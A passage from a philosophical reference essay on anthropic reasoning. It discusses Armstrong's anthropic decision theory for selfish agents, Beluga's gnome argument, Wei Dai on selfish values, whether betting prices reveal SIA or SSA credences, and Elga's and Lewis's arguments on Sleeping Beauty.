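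Armstrong calls one copy Sleeping Beauty and the other Snow White to tell them apart, but they are otherwise identical. Both exist if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, only one exists, and it is equally likely to be either. The table shows what Sleeping Beauty gains, by her own standards, if everyone who exists pays x for a coupon worth £1 on tails.

| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
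|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

A physically selfish agent cares about one particular person. If Snow White exists and Sleeping Beauty doesn't, Snow White's losses don't matter to her. Her expected gain is

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

and she pays up to 2/3. A psychologically selfish agent also ignores her copy when both of them exist. But when there is only one, she cares about that one, whichever it is, because it has the same mind. Her expected gain is ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, and she pays up to 1/2. By the same reasoning, a physically selfish government sends the expedition and a psychologically selfish one doesn't.

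Armstrong can't derive these prices from his principle that agents can commit their future selves. That principle doesn't cover successors with different preferences, and selfish copies have different preferences even if they are the same woman on different days. He therefore adds a principle of irrelevant inside details. Under this principle, agents should decide the same way in two situations if both have the same setup and the same possible linked decisions, each agent gets the same utility from each linked decision in both, and everyone knows this.

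The psychologically selfish agent has the same utilities as an average utilitarian who counts only copies, so she should pay the same price. The physically selfish agent's expected gain is half the total utilitarian's, and halving all of an agent's utilities doesn't change her choices. This match is less exact, because the total utilitarian loses x in the world where only Snow White exists and the physically selfish agent loses nothing there. The principle implies a price of 2/3 for the physically selfish agent only if it compares expected utilities and ignores how the utilities are spread across the worlds.

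The halving does matter for people with mixed motives. Someone who gives equal weight to the average utilitarian's concerns and the total utilitarian's will pay up to 3/5. Someone who combines the average utilitarian's concerns with physical selfishness will pay at most 4/7, because selfish concerns move her maximum price towards 2/3 by less than total utilitarian concerns would.

A causal decision theorist could object that any talk of linked decisions tacitly relies on evidential decision theory. Armstrong answers that even causal decision theorists would want other agents, including their own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents can think of it as a deal that benefits them all. A physically selfish agent seems to gain nothing from this deal, since she doesn't care whether her copy buys a coupon. But she hardly needs it, because everything in her column of the table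 comes from her own purchase.

The objection is more serious for the psychologically selfish agent. In the world where only Snow White exists, Snow White buys the coupon and loses x. If Sleeping Beauty counts only what her own purchase causes, she must ignore this loss, and her price rises to 2/3. She can keep it at 1/2 by regarding Snow White's purchase as her own, but then she has to explain why Snow White is her when alone and somebody else when both exist. Robert Nozick's theory of personal identity allows something like this, since on his view whether a later person is you can depend on whether a better candidate exists.

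### Whose side is the gnome on?

An earlier version of Armstrong's argument gave every selfish agent a price of 1/2. The forum user Beluga argued for 2/3 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* by imagining a gnome placed in each of the incubator's two cells before the coin toss. The gnomes don't know which cell will stay empty if the coin lands heads. A gnome that sees a human in its cell adopts that human's goals and gives advice about the coupon.

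The gnome was certain to see a human on tails and had an even chance of seeing one on heads, so once it sees one, ordinary updating gives tails a probability of 2/3. Halfers have no reason to object to this update, since the gnome existed all along. The gnome advises a selfish human to pay up to 2/3, and the human knows nothing relevant that the gnome doesn't.

But a gnome who reasons like this gives altruists bad advice. It tells total utilitarians to pay up to 4/5 and average utilitarians up to 2/3, when the best policies are 2/3 and 1/2 respectively. Beluga compares the mistake to the one that leads deciders to answer "yea" in Psy-kosh's puzzle. If the humans will be altruists, a gnome in an empty cell also cares how the human next door fares, and including that gnome's concerns in the calculation corrects the advice. The advice to egoists doesn't change, because a gnome in an empty cell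 has no selfish human to care about.

A commenter then altered the story so that each gnome adopts the goals of the nearest human. On heads, the gnome in the empty cell now cares about the human in the other one, and the expected gain for a selfish human becomes ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x. The gnomes therefore recommend paying no more than 1/2. Another participant replied that a selfish human should ignore this advice, because it depends partly on worlds she doesn't exist in and therefore doesn't care about. That is a good reply for a physically selfish human, but a psychologically selfish one would prefer the new gnomes' advice.

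Beluga also argued against the original gnomes from an egoist's point of view. An egoist cares about the person in her cell because she is that person. If the coin had landed the other way, somebody else might have been in the cell, and the egoist has no more connection with that person than with the person next door. Beluga suggested that an egoist who thinks this way should pay no more than 1/2.

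But paying 1/2 can lead to an odd change of mind. Suppose a selfish human doesn't know which cell she is in, so she averages over the people she might be and refuses a coupon at £0.55. The gnome then tells her that she is in cell B. On tails only one person can now be her, and she can rule out the half of the heads cases in which cell B is empty. That leaves a weight of 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads, so she would now pay up to 2/3. She could have predicted this before the gnome spoke, because learning that she was in the other cell would have changed her price in the same way. Which cell she is in is irrelevant, yet learning it changes her bet, as the coloured paper does in Technicolor Beauty.

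A psychologically selfish agent can avoid the change by continuing to count the loss in the world where only the other cell is occupied, as an updateless agent would. But she would then be refusing a coupon because of someone's loss in a world she now knows isn't actual, which is a strange reason for an egoist.

### Selfish philosophers

The two kinds of selfishness lead to different bets for Armstrong's Presumptuous Philosopher, who has no copies in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. A psychologically selfish philosopher knows that his copies will bet as he does, but he doesn't care what they win. He gets one payment if he is right about the larger universe and loses one stake if he is wrong. He therefore bets at even odds, and Armstrong sees no paradox.

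A physically selfish philosopher should consider how likely he is to exist in each universe. Suppose that all trillion trillion possible philosophers have an equal chance of being the one in the smaller universe. The probability that the universe is small and contains this particular philosopher is then ½ × 10⁻²⁴, while the probability that it is large is ½, and in that case he certainly exists. If he stakes S pounds to win one, his expected gain is

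½ × 1 − ½ × 10⁻²⁴ × S

which is positive for any stake below a trillion trillion pounds.

A total utilitarian accepts the same odds because of the number of people who would win, but the egoist, who can't appeal to that, accepts them because he almost certainly wouldn't exist to lose the bet if the universe were small. This is very close to the reasoning that originally seemed presumptuous. Beluga acknowledges that selfish agents seem to accept these extreme odds, but doesn't consider this a strong objection. Anyone who finds the objection strong can't use ADT to escape it without giving up physical selfishness.

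### Is it now a question about personal identity?

The names of the two kinds of selfishness come from two theories of what makes someone the same person over time, continuity of the body and continuity of the mind. Armstrong uses the names only as labels for preferences. He thinks people usually reason in the wrong direction, from a theory of who they are to a conclusion about whom they should care about. He would start with an agent's preferences and infer a useful concept of identity from them. Agents with different preferences could then have different concepts of identity without any of them being mistaken.

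Asking whom an agent cares about, rather than who is identical to whom, avoids some old puzzles. Suppose an old woman remembers being a lawyer, and the lawyer remembered being a student, but the old woman remembers nothing about the student. If memory makes people identical, then the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman isn't the student. This is incoherent as a theory of identity because identity is transitive. Caring doesn't have to be transitive, so the same pattern is only untidy as a description of whom each of them cares about.

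Preferences can also produce prices that match no anthropic principle. Armstrong mentions a "Sleeping Anti-Beauty", whose two selves in the tails world have opposed motives. Suppose that each resents the other's gain exactly as much as she enjoys her own. On tails the two gains cancel out, while on heads she still loses x, so she won't pay anything for the coupon. She bets as if tails were impossible, which neither SIA nor SSA implies. Armstrong describes psychological selfishness as an even mixture of Anti-Beauty and the total utilitarian, and this fits their values on tails, since the average of 0 and 2 − 2x is 1 − x.

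ADT determines what an agent with complete preferences should do, but complete preferences include preferences about worlds in which the agent doesn't exist. An egoist in the incubator who is considering a coupon at £0.60 knows that she exists either way, and that buying it will gain her £0.40 on tails and lose her £0.60 on heads. She wants to know how likely the coin is to have landed tails, so it seems odd to tell her that the right choice depends on how she feels about worlds without her.

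Those absent worlds matter only because ADT uses the probabilities from before anyone knew who would exist. An egoist who uses her current probabilities will pay 2/3 if she is a thirder and 1/2 if she is a halfer, whether she follows CDT or EDT. Beluga therefore thinks the most sensible way to turn the question about probability into one about a decision is to ask at what odds a selfish agent should bet.

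The physically selfish agent's price may also depend on an anthropic assumption. If she rules out the world where only Snow White exists, because she knows that she exists, she is left with probabilities of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails. These rescale to 1/3 and 2/3, the credences that SIA gives her. They follow from splitting the probability of heads evenly between the world where only she exists and the world where only Snow White does. Someone watching the incubator would see a coin toss and then a person, and might well deny that a second lottery had decided which possible person would appear.

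Armstrong raises a related worry in a footnote. The calculation resembles choosing behind a veil of ignorance, and he doubts that such a veil can hide whether one exists. A halfer who shares this doubt will say that the thirder's conclusion comes from the even split.

Egoists may also be wrong about who they are. Arnold Zuboff (1990) imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious side by side while someone exchanges bits of your bodies, one at a time, until all have changed places. You don't seem to have switched places with your duplicate at any stage, yet the result seems essentially the same as if you had. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings, though each will falsely appear to be the whole of that person's experience.

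If Zuboff is right, both coupons in the tails world belong to the same person. An egoist who wants as much money as possible should add up the gains from both and pay 2/3, even if she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Physical and psychological selfishness would then both rest on a mistake, because both treat the other awakening as somebody else's. Armstrong's view does not allow for such a mistake. So if there is an independent fact about which future experiences will be hers, his argument does not show that the egoist's price is a matter of values.

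### Agents that can change their values

An agent that can rewrite its own motives might not stay selfish for long. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist cares about both of her successors, so she wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other copy. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it will take the one unit for itself. The original therefore has a reason to make her successors care about each other before she is copied. Armstrong similarly says that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will want to.

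Even if selfish agents will turn into agents with shared goals, whose bets ADT already explains, those bets can still depend on whether the original adds up her successors' pleasures or averages them. The choice makes no difference in the commenter's example, because there are two successors whatever happens. But suppose a machine will copy her only if a coin lands tails, and she wants to fix in advance what her successors will pay for the usual coupon. If she adds up their gains, she sets the price at 2/3. If she thinks of herself as about to wake up as one of them at random, she averages their gains and sets it at 1/2.

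Her selfishness doesn't tell her whether to add or average over her successors. She has never had two before, and with a single future self, adding and averaging give the same result. So she has to choose between them before she can modify herself and write the new values. Self-modification can still help by ensuring that her successors won't work against each other, but it doesn't determine the odds.

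People created in the incubator don't even have an earlier self who could solve the problem for them. For altruists, Beluga imagines a benevolent creator who shares their goals and programs them with the best price. A creator can't share the goals of two egoists who each want everything for themselves. It could try to be fair to both, but it would then have to decide whether two people gaining a pound each is twice as good as one person gaining a pound.

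Wei Dai asks how an agent could come to have selfish values, and describes three designs. The first values its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent that maximises the reward it receives. The second is built with fixed values that include a detailed description of itself. The third begins by caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

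The agent with a built-in description of itself has no reason to change its values, but humans aren't born with such a description. The other two designs are unstable, as a problem called counterfactual mugging shows. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for some money, and on heads it gives you a larger sum if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, you want to be someone who pays. But once the coin has landed tails, an agent that cares only about what it perceives, or only about those who have seen tails, will refuse.

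In the incubator, the agent that stops caring about its copies as it learns starts out as an altruist. Two people in identical rooms have made the same observations, so each still cares about the other. They become selfish only when they learn something that tells them apart, such as a room number. Until then, they have to decide whether to add or average their welfare, as other altruists do.

One reader of Wei Dai's post objected that an agent can refer to itself without a detailed description. A computer can store a file's position on its own disk, and that number will pick out the right file as long as it stays on that machine. Humans might refer to themselves in a similar way, by being where they are. This may explain how ordinary selfishness is possible, but it doesn't help with copying. If someone duplicates the whole computer, the same number picks out a different file on each machine,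 and the number doesn't show how much the original should care about either.

An unstable agent could freeze its present selfish values before further observations change them. But a person might conclude that letting observations narrow her concern was a mistake, and rewind her values to an earlier point. If she rewinds to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Wei Dai doesn't say which is right. He also considers that people might reasonably keep a decision theory that looks irrational to avoid becoming too alien to themselves.

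In 2024 Wei Dai returned to the problem in a comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. The prediction there is that nearly all later agents will be updateless because their ancestors made them so. The same reasoning applies to indexical values. An agent who expects her successors to put themselves first, against her present wishes, has a reason to remove their indexical values if she can. Most agents at most times would then have no such values. Wei Dai suggested that updating anthropically may be right for agents with indexical values, and that we happen to be among the few such agents.

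The essay's defender replied that he didn't see why the rarity of indexical values should affect what *his* values are, and that he simply doesn't care about counterfactual worlds. This seems right, since a parent who learned that most future beings won't especially care about their own children would hardly take that as a reason to neglect hers. Another participant questioned whether an agent should want to bind its successors. Its successors will know more than it does, and few adults would be glad if their ten-year-old selves had fixed their values for good.

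## Can an agent's bets show which principle it believes?

The price Beauty will pay for a coupon depends on her decision theory and her values, as well as on whether she is a thirder or a halfer. To learn which she is, an observer who sees her pay £0.60 has to work out how much her decision theory and her values contributed to that price.

When Beauty considers a bet, each possible world w counts in proportion to a product of four factors:

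prior(w) × a(w) × c(w) × v(w)

Here prior(w) is the world's non-anthropic probability, 1/2 each for heads and tails. The anthropic weight, a(w), is 2 on tails under SIA, because two wakings fit her evidence, and 1 under SSA. The number of choices she counts as her own, c(w), is 2 on tails if she follows EDT and 1 if she follows CDT. How much she cares about each payoff she counts, v(w), is 1 on tails if she adds up her gains and 1/2 if she averages them over her two wakings. On heads she wakes only once, so a, c and v are all 1.

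Let W be the product of a, c and v on tails. If she buys at price x, she loses x on heads and gains W(1 − x) on tails, so she should pay at most W/(1 + W). If she is selfish and cares only about her present waking, W equals a under both CDT and EDT. Under CDT she counts one choice and cares fully about its payoff, so c and v are both 1. Under EDT she counts two choices on tails but cares about only one of the payoffs, so v averages 1/2 and c × v is again 1.

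The table gives the highest price for each combination, assuming that Beauty decides afresh whenever she wakes. The arithmetic is this reference's own.

| | Adds up gains | Averages over wakings | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA and EDT | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| SIA and CDT | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA and EDT | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA and CDT | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The twelve combinations yield four prices: 4/5 once, 2/3 five times, 1/2 five times and 1/3 once. The agent who pays 4/5 uses SIA, and the one who pays no more than 1/3 uses SSA. Four of the five who pay 2/3 use SIA, and four of the five who pay 1/2 use SSA. If an observer initially thought all twelve combinations equally likely, seeing Beauty pay 2/3 would make them 80% confident that she uses SIA.

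But the twelve are unlikely to be equally common. Someone who has read Briggs may well have chosen her anthropic principle to suit her decision theory. If she did, and she adds up her gains, she pays 2/3 whichever pair of principle and decision theory she chose, so her price is no evidence of which principle she believes.

The table also leaves out some possibilities. In his 2012 report *Anthropics: why probability isn't enough*, Armstrong complained that work on these problems overemphasized probabilities and neglected other factors, such as whether copies see themselves as acting together. How much responsibility each copy bears for a joint decision matters too. If an evidential halfer adds up her gains but takes only half the responsibility for each of two linked purchases, W falls from 2 to 1 and she pays 1/2, like a causal halfer.

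### Bets with forged money

As in Psy-kosh's puzzle, people can agree on a credence and still see that it is a bad guide to betting. In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb (2006) describe a fair coin toss followed by an offer to bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, someone has swapped all the notes for perfect forgeries. You should refuse the bet at any odds, since you can only lose real money or win fake money. But the offer looks the same either way, so your credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

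In their second case, you receive two offers. On tails both are real, while on heads one is real and you hallucinate the other. You can't tell whether the offer in front of you is real. Bradley and Leitgeb give a probability of 1/4 to each of the four possible offers, two on tails and two on heads. If the offers are for Beauty's usual coupon, buying is then worth

¼(1 − x) + ¼(1 − x) + ¼(−x) + ¼ × 0 = ½ − ¾x

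You should therefore pay up to 2/3, although you think heads and tails are equally likely. Bradley and Leitgeb say this is because the size or existence of the bet depends on the outcome, and you can't detect this from the offer. They think Sleeping Beauty's case is only slightly different, since she is unconscious instead of hallucinating, and amnesia keeps her from knowing whether an offer is the first or the second. On their view, the bets that protect her from Hitchcock's Dutch book give her no reason to believe that heads has probability 1/3.

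Bradley and Leitgeb are right that the bets alone don't support that belief. But a thirder can accept this and still object to the small step. In the hallucination case you have two experiences of receiving an offer however the coin lands, so SIA and SSA both give heads a probability of 1/2. Beauty has one such experience on heads and two on tails, and thirders consider that difference relevant. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* rejects Bradley and Leitgeb's diagnosis for another reason, defending halfers by arguing that Beauty can be vulnerable to a Dutch book without being irrational.

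### Better-designed bets

The observer could try to hold v fixed by paying all the winnings into a fund for a cause Beauty supports and taking the price of each coupon out of the same fund. A pound then does the same good whichever waking it comes from, so v is 1 in both worlds and only the first column of the table is left. That column still contains 2/3 twice. What happens to the money afterwards affects only v, so no way of sharing it out can separate SIA with CDT from SSA with EDT. If Beauty is selfish, she won't care about the fund, and the observer will learn nothing from her choices.

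Another way is to count only one of Beauty's two purchases on tails. The researchers pick it at random, cancel the other and don't tell her which one counts. This halves W for everyone. The prices 4/5, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 become 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, and any two agents who paid the same price before still do.

The researchers learn more if they sell the coupon only on Monday and tell Beauty what day it is. She then has only one purchase to count under either decision theory, and SIA and SSA with the minimal reference class both give tails a probability of 1/2. Under these two principles, the price she will pay depends only on her values. She pays up to 1/2 if she is selfish or adds up her gains, and up to 1/3 if she averages over her wakings, because on tails a gain to one of two wakings raises the average by only half as much. But if she is a halfer whose reference class contains all her wakings,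 her credence in tails falls to 1/3 when she learns it is Monday, so she pays up to 1/3 even if she adds up her gains.

Ideally, the observer would unlink Beauty's choices without telling her the day. Having her toss a separate coin to decide whether to buy isn't enough. If she buys with probability p at each waking, her two purchases on tails are independent, but she still expects to make 2p purchases on tails and p on heads. Her choice of p at one waking is also evidence that she chooses the same p at the other.

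A more promising method is to show her a random ten-digit number each time she wakes. If the coin lands tails, the numbers at her two wakings will almost certainly differ, and she may regard her choice on seeing one number as unrelated to her choice on seeing another. If so, c is 1 even under EDT. If the winnings go into the shared fund, a thirder then pays 2/3, and a halfer whose reference class contains all her wakings pays 1/2.

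This separates SIA from one kind of SSA. But a halfer who uses the minimal reference class reacts to the number as she did to Titelbaum's coloured paper. Her credence in heads drops to about 1/3 and she pays 2/3, so the experiment has changed the belief it was supposed to measure.

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) gives a simple case in which the two kinds of halfer disagree. Researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday, whatever the results. On Monday they show her the first coin and on Tuesday the second, but she can't tell the coins or the days apart. If she sees heads, how confident should she be that the coins match?

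With the minimal class, Beauty sees heads and rules out only the world where both coins landed tails. The coins match in one of the three equally likely worlds that remain, so her answer is 1/3. It would also have been 1/3 if she had seen tails. If she instead treats her waking as a random draw from her wakings in the actual world, seeing heads was certain if both coins landed heads and had a probability of 1/2 if only one did. Her answer is then 1/2, the same as the thirder's. Conitzer considers 1/3 indefensible, partly because Beauty knows that her credence will return to 1/2 as soon as she learns what day it is.

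Conitzer then has the researchers save on drugs by waking Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed heads. Both kinds of halfer now answer 1/3, while the thirder still answers 1/2. The observer still can't use bets to tell an evidential halfer from a causal thirder, because Beauty now wakes twice if the coins match and once if they don't. An evidential halfer who adds up her gains counts two bets when the coins match, so she will pay up to £0.50 for a coupon that pays £1 on a match, as a causal thirder does.

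### Measuring each factor separately

The observer could combine the results of several experiments instead of relying on one bet. On Sunday, thirders and halfers agree about the coin and Beauty has only one choice to make, so the observer can test her values by offering her two tickets. One gives her a chocolate at every waking if the coin lands tails, and the other gives her y chocolates at her only waking if it lands heads. She is indifferent between the tickets when y is 2 if she adds up her gains, or when y is 1 if she averages them.

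Her choice in Newcomb's problem can then show whether she follows CDT or EDT. Suppose she adds up her gains, takes only the closed box and pays up to 2/3 for the coupon. Then W is 2, c is 2 and v is 1, so a must be 1 and she appears to be a halfer. If she had paid up to 4/5, she would have appeared to be a thirder.

It is reasonable to infer someone's principle from her bets, but each step needs an assumption. If Beauty thinks she might be the predictor's simulation, she may take one box even though she follows CDT. If she is updateless, or committed herself on Sunday to a price for the week, her credence on waking doesn't affect what she pays. An updateless thirder who adds up her gains would take one box and pay 2/3, so the observer would wrongly classify her as a halfer.

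The method is least reliable for an egoist. On Sunday she cares about both her later selves, but on Monday she may care only about her Monday self, so the tickets don't show what she will value when she buys the coupon.

Such tests may still be needed in the selfish column of the table. W equals a there, so the price is her credence in tails, but only if she bets on her current credences. If she follows ADT, she uses no anthropic credence, and pays 2/3 if she is physically selfish and 1/2 if she is psychologically selfish. A price of 2/3 could therefore come from her belief about the coin or from her idea of which possible people matter to her.

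Telling her which room she is in removes only part of this uncertainty. Suppose that in the incubator, heads leaves one of the two rooms empty, and either room is equally likely to be the empty one.

| Selfish agent | Price before she learns her room | Price after |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Physically selfish, using ADT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Halfer, both people in the reference class | 1/2 | 1/2 |
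| Psychologically selfish, using ADT | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halfer, minimal reference class | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Only the halfer with the minimal reference class changes her price. The observer still can't tell a thirder from a physically selfish agent, or a halfer with the wider class from a psychologically selfish agent.

It is hard to think of a bet that could show which principle an agent believes. The two kinds of selfishness differ over a world in which the agent doesn't exist but her copy does. She can't cause anything to happen in that world, so she has no ordinary way to pay to improve it.

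### Choices and probabilities in general

Even the Sunday tickets don't reveal Beauty's values unless the observer assumes that she thinks the coin is fair. If she is indifferent when y is 2, she might be adding up her gains, or she might be averaging them and think tails twice as likely as heads. Decision theorists call this ambiguity the problem of state-dependent utility, and it arises even without copies or lost memories.

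Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, she acts as if she were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. Many took this to mean that choices reveal beliefs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why it doesn't follow. Let p(s) be the agent's probability for a state s, let u(x) be the utility of a prize x, and let q be any other set of probabilities that gives no state zero. Then

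p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x)

The left side describes someone with probabilities p who values the prize equally in every state. The right side describes someone with probabilities q who cares p(s)/q(s) times as much about the prize in state s. They assign the same expected utility to every option, so they always make the same choices. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same in every state, and the agent's choices can't show whether this is true.

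Baccelli adapts an illustration from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Here is a version with dollars and euros. If a certain party wins an election, a dollar will buy one euro, and if it loses, a dollar will buy half a euro. A trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the party wins and receiving a dollar if it loses. Someone who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives the party a 1/2 chance of winning. But this means she is also indifferent between one euro if it wins and half a euro if it loses, so someone who instead assumes this of a euro will conclude that she gives the party a 1/3 chance.

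Beauty can also make the same bet under either principle. A selfish causal halfer gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each and cares equally about a pound in either world. A causal thirder who averages over her wakings gives heads 1/3 and tails 2/3, but cares half as much about each pound on tails. Both would pay up to £0.50 for the coupon.

Frank Ramsey hoped to avoid this difficulty by starting from an "ethically neutral" event, one that the agent doesn't mind either way. Baccelli replies that assuming there is such an event assumes the problem is already solved. Beauty's coin would be a poor candidate anyway, because in the incubator case it determines how many people exist, and a total utilitarian who expects them to be happy would care how it lands.

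Some decision theorists hold that choices can reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli argues that, under some assumptions, such influence is enough but not strictly necessary, and that some alternatives to expected utility theory suffer less from the problem. It isn't clear that this helps with Beauty. In the usual story, the coin has landed before she wakes, so she can't influence it. Thirders and halfers agree on its chance of landing heads but disagree about what she should infer from being awake, and she can't influence that either.

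The observer could ask Beauty which principle she believes. Economists who try to derive beliefs from choices alone rule this out as a matter of method, but Baccelli quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau, who concludes that "unsubstantiated verbal reports" are the only way to reveal a person's true probabilities. Beauty's answer may be unreliable, and she may not know what she believes. But an observer who can't tell which principle she believes shouldn't conclude that there is no fact about it, any more than a doctor should when a limp doesn't show whether a patient's hip or knee hurts.

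### Probability as a measure of caring

The argument that SIA is a way of valuing copies because no choice can distinguish the two would apply to every probability. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain likely or may hate getting wet, and for any probability of rain we can find a degree of dislike that explains her choices. By the same reasoning, the belief that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads would also be a value.

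Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) leans towards accepting this. The post treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds and considers four meanings for them. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. Perhaps all of them are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in. Some worlds might be more real than others. Or all of them might be real, with the weights measuring how much you care about each.

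On every interpretation, you need weights before you have observed anything, and it is hard to see what could justify them. For example, some theorists favour worlds that a short computer program could generate, but a program's length depends on the computer, and you have no observations to help you choose one. Wei Dai finds this arbitrariness easiest to accept if the weights measure how much you care about each world, because people may have arbitrary values. Dai also concedes that this may only turn the problem into another hard problem about values.

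A commenter objected that if he could choose his weights, he would care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Wei Dai replied that the commenter presumably doesn't do this, and asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real. The commenter agreed that this was a good point, but said he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and had only failed. Wei Dai's reply shows that hardly anyone has such weights, but not that someone who did have them would be making a mistake.

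A drawback of treating probabilities as measures of caring is that it can excuse the gambler's fallacy. On the ordinary view, a gambler who bets on red after five blacks is wrong about the wheel. If probabilities measure how much he cares about different worlds, he may still have miscalculated what his own weights imply, which is roughly how Wei Dai explains wishful thinking. But if he really does care more about worlds where red follows a run of blacks, he has made no mistake.

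Some people accept this drawback. A later forum post, *what does probability really mean*, says that many people seem to prefer the caring interpretation, though its author has reservations about it. *Probabilities are not the right concept* starts with a 10% chance of rain tomorrow rather than an anthropic puzzle, and denies that this figure refers to any tangible fact about the world.

Someone who shares Wei Dai's view regards all probabilities as values, so she can call SIA a value but can't contrast it with ordinary beliefs. The view is also hard to reconcile with the claim that agents *choose* SIA or SSA as a value. Wei Dai connects it with updateless decision theory, in which an agent weights worlds by prior(w) and never multiplies by a(w). Since prior(w) already represents how much she cares about each world, and c(w) and v(w) represent how she combines her copies' gains, she doesn't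 need an anthropic principle.

Someone who treats SIA as a value but the coin's fairness as a fact needs a reason that applies only to anthropic cases. One possible reason is that observed frequencies can correct a belief about a coin or the weather, whereas the frequency of heads in Beauty's case depends on whether she counts wakings or experiments. That argument is about evidence, and its strength doesn't depend on how well bets reveal credences.

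### What a credence does besides guide bets

The argument from betting also assumes that credences serve no purpose beyond betting. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, comes close to saying this about rational action. Agents who are unsure of their location and may occupy several of the possible locations in turn can avoid Dutch books by acting on their betting odds instead of their credences. Rees therefore suggests that rational action depends on the odds rather than the credences, and asks which of the two decision theory should start from.

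Even if Rees is right about action, people also use credences to form expectations, to explain what they see and to decide which questions are still open. Suppose two Beauties, a causal thirder and an evidential halfer, both want to raise as much money as possible for the same charity. Each would pay up to 2/3 for the coupon. But if the researchers then showed each of them a cup with the coin hidden under it, the thirder would expect the coin to be tails, while the halfer would have no expectation either way.

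Caring about a world is also different from expecting to be in it. A mother whose son is missing may organise her life around the possibility that he is alive, because her efforts matter only if he is, even while she believes he is probably dead. If we described her only by the product of her probabilities and her concerns, we could not distinguish her from a mother who is confident that her son will come home.

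A critic could answer that an expectation is also a small bet, since Beauty feels a little disappointment whenever she is wrong. Briggs's argument about errors would then apply to disappointments, and whether Beauty should favour tails would depend on whether she cares about her total or average disappointment. But if she chose her expectations for this reason, she would be managing her feelings. She could still wonder, as she waited for the researchers to lift the cup, how likely the coin was to show tails.

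## Are there reasons to believe SIA or SSA that do not depend on values or decisions?

While Beauty waits for the researchers to lift the cup, she has nothing to buy and nobody to help, and she only wants to know how likely the coin is to show tails. Elga and the philosopher David Lewis both tried to answer that question from her evidence alone. They agree that if the coin landed tails, she has no reason to think Monday likelier than Tuesday, and that she should update in the ordinary way if the researchers tell her it is Monday. They disagree about whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 before or after she hears this news. Elga thinks it should rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and Lewis thinks it should rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

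Elga argues that once Beauty learns it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and the researchers may not even have tossed it yet. So before she learns this, she should think "heads and Monday" exactly as likely as "tails and Monday". She should also think "tails and Monday" as likely as "tails and Tuesday", because the two wakings are alike. These are the only three possibilities, so each has a probability of 1/3.

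Lewis starts from Sunday, when Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. Only new evidence that bears on the coin should change it, and she knew all along that she would wake. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2 when she wakes, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to ½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = 2/3. This conflicts with the principal principle, which Lewis had made famous and which says that credences should match known chances. But the principle has an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, which bears on the outcome other than through its chance. Lewis claims that "it is Monday" is inadmissible because it tells Beauty something about the future, namely that she is not now in it.

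*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halfing, raises an objection to Elga. Suppose that waking is the evidence that lowers Beauty's credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of waking given heads must then be two-thirds of the overall probability of waking, and therefore less than 1. But she is certain to wake if the coin lands heads.

A thirder can answer that Beauty learns "the researchers wake me today", which is more specific than "I wake at some point". If today is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday, the probability that they wake her today is 1/2 on heads, 1 on tails and 3/4 overall. Her evidence is therefore two-thirds as likely on heads as it is overall, which lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. But Beauty never gets to hold those probabilities of being woken, because she can consider the question only when the researchers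 have already woken her.

### What a dreamer would believe

In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) describes a version of the problem in which Beauty has a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday mornings. She knows that she is dreaming and can reason perfectly well. The researchers wake her in the afternoon under the usual rule, always on Monday and on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. A drug erases her memory of Monday, including the dream.

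During the dream there are four possibilities, heads or tails on Monday or Tuesday. Ackermans gives each a probability of 1/4 because the coin is fair, the two dreams are alike, and the day has nothing to do with the coin. Beauty knows the rule for waking her, but she learns nothing from it about the day or the coin until she sees whether the researchers wake her. Similarly, if a friend promises to raise his hand in a minute if and only if it is Monday or his coin landed tails, you learn nothing about the day or the coin until the minute is up. When the researchers wake Beauty, she rules out "heads and Tuesday". Three equally likely possibilities remain, so her credence in heads is 1/3.

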